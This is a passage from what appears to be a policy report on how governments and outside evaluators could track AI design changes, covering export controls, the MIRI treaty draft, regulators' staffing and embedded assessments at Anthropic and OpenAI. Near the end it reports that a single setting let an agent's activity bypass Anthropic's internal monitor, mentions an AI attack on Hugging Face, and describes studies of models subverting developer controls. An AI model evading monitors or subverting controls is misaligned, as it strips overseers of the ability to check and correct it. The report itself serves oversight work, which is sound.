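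The automatic licence is generous, but it would also give officials a record of each release and a step at which they could later start refusing them. For now, the list would mainly help the state control deals between companies. 荣 connects it to Manus, a Chinese start-up that makes AI agents. Manus moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in 2025, then agreed to sell itself to Meta. Chinese officials prohibited the sale in April 2026, and the companies abandoned it. A government can undo an acquisition, but it has no comparable way to take back the knowledge of engineers who have moved to Singapore.

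The ministries accepted comments until 15 November. The catalogue's December 2023 revision came a year after its draft and took effect immediately, according to Covington's *China revises catalogue of technologies prohibited or restricted from export* (2023). The next revision, in July 2025, came about six months after its draft. The October 2026 draft already has some force. Since 16 October, anyone who transfers or licenses a listed technology abroad has had to register the recipient, purpose and expected price with the Ministry of Commerce beforehand, even if the transfer was already under way.

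China's list and MIRI's draft have almost opposite aims. China wants its companies to keep making discoveries, and it wants a say in who else gets the unpublished ones. MIRI's draft, by Scher and colleagues, is meant to prevent anyone from making certain discoveries.

### Small experiments and large training runs

A ban on discovering new algorithms is much harder to enforce, as the transformer's history shows. "Attention Is All You Need", the paper that introduced the transformer, estimates that training its larger translation model took 2.3 × 10¹⁹ operations. A single H100 at half its peak speed could do that in 13 hours, and the total is less than 1/400 of the level at which the MIRI draft starts monitoring. Chip monitoring would not have detected the experiment, so inspectors would have had to learn of it from an informer or from the paper itself.

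Turning such an idea into a frontier model, however, requires large training runs, first to learn whether the improvement persists at scale and then to benefit from it. The whitelist applies at this stage, and it is probably the most enforceable of the research controls.

It still depends on inspectors who can recognise an unlisted method in unfamiliar code. They might disagree, for example, about whether linear attention counts as attention.

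The controls on people look weaker. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for frontier research, few enough for governments to rely on interviews and whistleblowers. That argument was reasonable in 2025, but AI systems now do a growing share of the work, and an AI agent that runs experiments will not act as a whistleblower. The draft aims to stop development before AI can automate research. It acknowledges that if such systems already exist, governments would also have to control how people use finished models, which is much more intrusive.

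Defenders can answer that a ban could work without stopping every experiment, because it would end most publication, hiring and investment in the field, and a researcher working in secret makes slower progress than an open community. They can also point to 1940, when the physicist Leo Szilard and his colleagues withheld a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists got the measurement wrong, turned to heavy water and never obtained enough of it. Withholding the result may have delayed the German weapons programme for years. However, those physicists kept quiet voluntarily, in wartime, and most of the underlying science was already public.

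Critics can object that the draft would hinder safety research, which often uses the same methods as capabilities research. For example, a researcher who wants to make models' reasoning easier to read may need a new training algorithm, but testing it with more than 10²² operations would require the consent of two rival governments. Either government could also use its veto to protect its own industry. Inspectors would see every large developer's code and data, and Scher and colleagues admit that secrets might leak.

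They also admit that a government could abuse a system for tracking chips and researchers. They reply that the present course is worse, because a company that built a controllable superintelligence might leave between one and ten people with unrivalled power. This argument is persuasive only to people who already think superintelligence is likely to arrive fairly soon. For anyone who doubts that, the draft imposes definite losses, including delayed medical and scientific advances, to prevent a speculative one.

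Scher and colleagues do not expect governments to sign the treaty soon, and propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. Delay would weaken the treaty's limits, because developers can train better models with the same computation as algorithms improve. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, as Scher and colleagues estimate, 10²⁴ operations in late 2026 will achieve what took 9 × 10²⁴ two years earlier, which is more than DeepSeek used to train V3 at the time. A developer could therefore stay within the draft's strictest limit and still train a better model than V3.

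## Which institutions can see and follow design changes

The MIRI draft relies on a technical body that nobody has set up. Several existing bodies could set or update design rules, but most of them see little of what developers are building.

### Powers and access

| Body | Power over designs | View inside companies |
|---|---|---|
| US Bureau of Industry and Security | Binding limits on exported chips and chipmaking machines | Licence applications, export records, documents it subpoenas |
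| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | None | Models that companies choose to share |
| EU AI Office | Duties for general-purpose models, backed by inspections and fines | Technical documents on request, including the architecture |
| UK AI Security Institute | None | Models that companies choose to share |
| China's Ministry of Commerce | Export licences for listed technologies | Contracts and technical details in applications |
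| Cyberspace Administration of China | Registration of chatbots before public launch | Test results, and explanations of algorithms on request |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | None of its own; members agree on lists and write their own laws | Nothing |

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, has the strongest legal claim to information about architecture. The AI Act requires most providers of general-purpose models to keep a technical file that includes the architecture and the number of parameters, and the office can ask for this file. When it evaluates a model, it can also request access to the model, including the source code. An official who read in September that GPT-6 Astra contained loops could have asked OpenAI about them. However, a provider that changes its architecture only has to update the file. It has to notify the Commission about training compute but not about a new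 design, so officials must know when to ask.

In September 2024, the US Bureau of Industry and Security proposed that developers report large training runs every quarter, which would have given it a regular view of model development. It never finished the rule, and President Trump revoked the underlying order four months later. The bureau's powers over AI are still mostly limited to chips.

China's cyberspace regulator can require a company to explain how its algorithms work and where its training data came from, but in practice it tests what a chatbot says. Under a 2024 technical standard, companies must ask the model at least 1,000 test questions and get acceptable answers to 90% of them. The rules also exempt models not offered to the Chinese public, so a laboratory can use a new architecture internally without registering it.

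The American center and the British institute can test open models without permission, but they depend on the developer to test closed ones. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*, a newsletter issue from April 2026, criticised such testing and reported that the American center was about to get a new director. The British institute's unfinished tests of Astra suggest that skilled staff don't help much if the company controls the timetable.

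### Staff and money

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is the best documented of these bodies. By GAO's count, its funded positions rose from 403 in 2013 to 585 in 2024, but it had no long-term plan for how many people it needed. Its *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025) asked for $303 million and 830 positions. Congress gave it $235 million, according to *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* (Torres, 2026). BIS asked for $450 million for fiscal year 2027, and *BIS looks to significantly expand enforcement in FY 2027* puts the number of positions at 1,077.

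Most of the new money would pay for investigators. In *FY27 BIS Budget*, the bureau's head, Kessler (2026), told Congress in July that his enforcement officials had more cases than they could handle. He asked to raise their budget from $122 million to $301 million and their positions from 299 to 669, with 65 officials stationed abroad instead of 25. He also asked for 38 more engineers and technical experts, at a cost of $11.7 million. The bureau would gain almost ten enforcement positions for each new technical one. That makes sense if the main problem is smuggling, but investigators cannot work out which chip properties will matter in two years.

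The other bodies are smaller or spread over more subjects.

- **US Center for AI Standards and Innovation.** Congress allowed up to $10 million for it in 2024, when it was called the AI Safety Institute.
- **UK AI Security Institute.** In 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff and about £66 million a year. It is probably the strongest government team for testing models, although it has no power to regulate them.
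- **EU AI Office.** It had a little over 125 staff in 2025, many of them lawyers and policy officials. A panel of up to 60 outside scientists advises it part-time. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, has well over 2,000 staff, but they cover everything from crops to nuclear safety.
- **Chinese regulators.** Neither the commerce ministry nor the cyberspace regulator publishes comparable figures for technical staff working on AI.

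The Wassenaar Arrangement has only a small secretariat in Vienna, and its members supply the expertise. Its larger problem is that all 42 members must agree to any change in its export control lists. Russia is a member, so since it invaded Ukraine in 2022, the countries it is fighting or threatening have needed its consent to tighten those lists. In 2024 the United States, Japan, the Netherlands, Britain and others adopted similar national controls on quantum computers and some chipmaking equipment without waiting for the full membership to agree. Neither China nor Taiwan, where TSMC makes most advanced chips, is a member.

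### Standards for AI and for hardware

Engineers often settle a design question in a standards committee before any official hears of it. Standards are voluntary, but a company that ignores one may make a product that does not work with anyone else's.

The committees that write AI standards have mostly not addressed architecture. ISO and IEC, two international standards organisations, run a joint committee on AI. It published its vocabulary of AI terms in July 2022, four months before ChatGPT came out, and then had to start an amendment on generative AI. The committee's best-known standard, published in December 2023, covers how an organisation manages its use of AI, and a company can comply with it whatever kind of model it uses.

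CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, have a more direct legal role. Once the Commission has accepted their harmonised standards, a company that follows them is presumed to comply with the corresponding parts of the AI Act. In May 2023 the Commission asked for standards on high-risk uses such as hiring, with a deadline of April 2025. The committees missed it, and in October 2025 they agreed to skip some voting stages to finish the main standards by the end of 2026. None of the standards was meant to describe a permissible model architecture.

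Hardware standards committees get much closer to design. JEDEC, an association of more than 300 companies, sets computer memory standards. In April 2025 it published HBM4, the fourth main generation of the high-bandwidth memory used in accelerators, a little over three years after the third. HBM4 doubled the data connections in each stack to 2,048 and allowed about two terabytes a second per stack. Anyone who read the standard could calculate that an accelerator with eight stacks would reach about 16 terabytes a second. That month, US officials told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell China a chip with a quarter of that bandwidth.

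### How the industry agreed on a 4-bit number format

The standard Kimi K3 uses for its weights shows how quickly companies can agree on a design when they want to. Microsoft had used a related format in its own data-centre chips and described it in a 2020 paper. In February 2023, researchers at Microsoft and Meta published an improved version. The two companies wrote a common specification with AMD, Arm, Intel, Nvidia and Qualcomm. The Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares data-centre designs, published it that September.

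The format stores numbers in blocks of 32. Each number gets four bits, enough for a sign and one of the values 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. Each block also has an 8-bit scale factor, which is always a power of two. If the largest number in a block is 0.375 and the scale is 1/16, the chip stores it as 6, because 6/16 is 0.375. A weight of 0.1 would be 1.6 on the same scale, so the chip rounds it to 1.5 and later reads it back as about 0.094. A block takes 32 × 4 + 8, or 136 bits, which is 4.25 bits per number instead of the usual 16.

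Nvidia announced chips that supported the format in March 2024, and AMD did the same in June 2025. In August 2025, OpenAI used it for most of the weights in its open gpt-oss models, 11 months before K3 appeared. The companies took seven months to get from a research paper to a standard, and about two more years to reach a widely used model.

Nvidia also built its own 4-bit format, with blocks of 16 numbers and a more precise scale factor. It takes 4.5 bits per number but loses less accuracy than the common standard. A regulator who had written that standard into law would have had to decide almost at once whether Nvidia's version complied.

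No government had to approve any of this, but it affects export controls because a chip's TPP depends on the number formats it supports. Officials could learn a good deal by following such committees, since the published specifications are free to read and companies usually agree on them before the first compatible chips reach customers.

### How long a change takes

The table compares some changes to rules and standards, including several from earlier cases.

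| Change | Time taken |
|---|---|
| US letter restricting Nvidia's H20, April 2025 | Immediate effect |
| US rule allowing H200 sales to China | About 5 weeks from the president's announcement |
| Chinese rules for public chatbots, 2023 | 4 months from draft to entry into force |
| Open Compute Project's 4-bit format, 2023 | 7 months from research paper to standard |
| Recent revisions of China's export catalogue | 6 to 12 months from draft |
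| Wassenaar's switch to weighted teraflops, 2005 | 1 to 2 years from the experts' agreement |
| European standards for high-risk AI | About 3½ years, on the committees' 2025 plan |
| EU threshold for training compute | No change 23 months after France's request |

Fast changes need the consent of few people. The US Bureau of Industry and Security can issue a binding rule without consulting anyone first, but the government dropped the H20 chip ban as easily as it had imposed it. The Wassenaar Arrangement's control lists are much more stable, largely because any member can block a change.

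Some of these times are short enough for a government to write a rule before a model comes out. Moonshot released K3 nine months after its paper on Kimi Linear, so a government that moved as fast as China did on chatbots could have written a rule for that architecture before the release. It would have needed someone who had read the paper, expected the design to work at a much larger scale and could say what was wrong with it, and that person would have been harder to find than the legal authority.

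### Firms at the bottlenecks

A few companies can impose a design change faster than any government because the rest of the industry depends on them. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. Its newest machines expose about 429 square millimetres at a time, half the area of the standard ones. Chip designers using them for a large accelerator will have to join smaller pieces of silicon together or print the chip in two halves.

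Governments can use this power by regulating the supplier. The Netherlands has kept ASML's extreme-ultraviolet machines out of China since 2019 by withholding an export licence. Licensing officials can control a few dozen very large machines a year far more easily than they can track millions of chips.

A customer must send TSMC the complete layout of a chip before TSMC can make it, which can be many months before the public learns that the chip exists. Regulators would like the same access. But a layout does not show who will own the chip, and TSMC's dies still reached Huawei. In January 2025 the US government told foundries to assume that an advanced processor needs a licence unless an approved designer or packaging company vouches that it falls below the limits. The rule makes foundries check their customers as well as the layouts they receive. It also gives foundries a reason to turn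 away small, unfamiliar designers, including honest ones.

Nvidia decides which number formats and link speeds most developers can use, and its Fleet Intelligence software can report where customers' chips are. Its interests only partly match the public's, as its redesigned chips for China showed.

Cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft rent accelerators to developers and can monitor how the chips are used. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, note that these companies already meter usage for billing and could cut off a customer immediately. The memo was written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a California think tank, and draws on discussions with an expert group. Some members warned that a customer might split a job among ten clusters, which would require a monitoring threshold ten times lower. To catch a run of 10²⁶ operations, for example,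 providers would have to report jobs of 10²⁵, which would include many more ordinary customers. Providers might also have to compare payment details and timing across accounts to link related jobs.

A customer's bill shows how many chips they used and for how long, but not the architecture. Tang and Tran ask whether the intelligence agencies are now better placed than the export-control bureau to supply the detailed information that enforcement needs. They may well be better placed to supply information on smuggling and hidden data centres. It is harder to imagine an American intelligence agency routinely examining the code of American companies, and few people would want it to.

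### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Since March 2026, a few private organisations have had closer access to AI companies than most governments get. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the first pilot. One employee of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks testing how Anthropic monitors its internal AI agents and found that changing a single setting let an agent's activity bypass the monitor entirely. In the summer, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack on Hugging Face, though they could not question the model involved.

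On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced a more permanent arrangement. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with access similar to that of its own risk assessors, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can remove information in agreed categories and decides what belongs in them. These terms are an improvement on those of a METR review from the same month, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from a company document, and Anthropic could have blocked publication.

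METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) illustrates what an outside assessor can learn with deeper access. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic showed METR benchmark scores for unreleased models and internal training measurements, and let it talk to researchers. Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had before October 2025. They were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason.

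An agency that monitored only compute would have missed that acceleration. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it might help other developers go faster. METR could say where a removal mattered, so readers know roughly what they are missing, but they still have to largely trust the conclusion.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and describes work with four organisations. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. Goodfire will study models' internal workings during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert their developers' controls. Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's alignment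 tests.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce is also not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, where outsiders would first encounter a new architecture.

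### Whether the access reaches architecture

An assessor at OpenAI could learn how a model is built. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the company's list of what assessors may receive, which includes source code, training data and technical documentation. But each assessor gets only what its own project needs, and none of the four projects is specifically about architecture. Apollo's comes closest, because it will examine whether a monitor could detect the reasoning behind an attempt at subversion. If a new model did much more of its reasoning in its internal states, Apollo would have good reason to ask why.

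Telling the public about design changes would be harder. OpenAI can request the removal of intellectual property, which might well include the opaque serial depth that Redwood wants evaluators to publish. Apollo is also not allowed to publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Anthropic calls information about compute and training commercially sensitive, and presumably regards an unpublished architecture the same way.

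Under the announced terms, Transluce will give its complete report to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and can take disputes to the same committee, but the terms do not provide for sharing findings with a government. Charnock and colleagues, most of whom work at the research organisation GovAI, recommend that evaluators also be able to take a serious problem to a government body if the company and its board fail to deal with it. The EU AI Office can already demand information it needs to check compliance with the AI Act, which could include an unredacted assessment. Illinois has also passed SB 315, which requires large frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year, though the audit covers compliance with that law and not the design of models.

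Anthropic has compared METR's staff to resident bank examiners. The comparison is fair for daily access but not for authority, since bank examiners work for the government and have legal powers. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic socially to act as a check, and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it has granted. The last point seems the most serious. METR has been candid about what Anthropic removed, which suggests that it is willing to embarrass Anthropic, but it cannot stop a training run or insist on staying.

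### Would more staff and access be enough?

There are strong reasons to doubt that any existing institution can keep up with design changes. The US export-control bureau can change a rule overnight but knows little about unreleased models. The evaluators know more but cannot make rules. The EU AI Office has legal power and a right to information, yet the Commission has still not revised its compute threshold. Meanwhile, a lab can start training a different architecture within weeks, and AI systems are speeding up the labs' work.

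The usual reply to doubts about regulators' ability to follow design changes is that governments have never properly tried. ARI (2026), a Washington advocacy group, urged Congress to give the bureau its full $215 million increase. That is less than Nvidia earned from H20 sales in an average month before the ban, so cost is hardly a serious objection. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to work inside companies continuously and publish detailed reports at least every quarter. Lawmakers could also delegate more decisions, so that an agency can change a threshold without a new statute.

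Some past failures support this. A chip engineer could have worked out in an afternoon that Nvidia would get around the 2022 export rule by slowing the links between its chips. Additional engineers would probably also have noticed earlier that memory bandwidth was becoming valuable, since developers were already discussing it. And an evaluator with access to source code could have settled the argument about Astra's loops in a day or two.

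More staff would have made less difference in other cases, because a larger agency could pursue an unclear aim more efficiently but could not choose the aim. The EU has not settled what its threshold is for, and the H20 came back on sale for political reasons. Tang and Tran similarly argue that the US government has not decided what it wants export controls as a whole to achieve.

Access is the easiest of the three remedies and the most likely to help soon. A duty to tell a regulator in confidence about a large change in architecture would place little burden on a developer, and the EU already has a right to ask for most of the information. It would be harder to decide who in government should hold such valuable secrets, and companies will want a say in that. Anthropic plans to publish a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding,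 access and independence.
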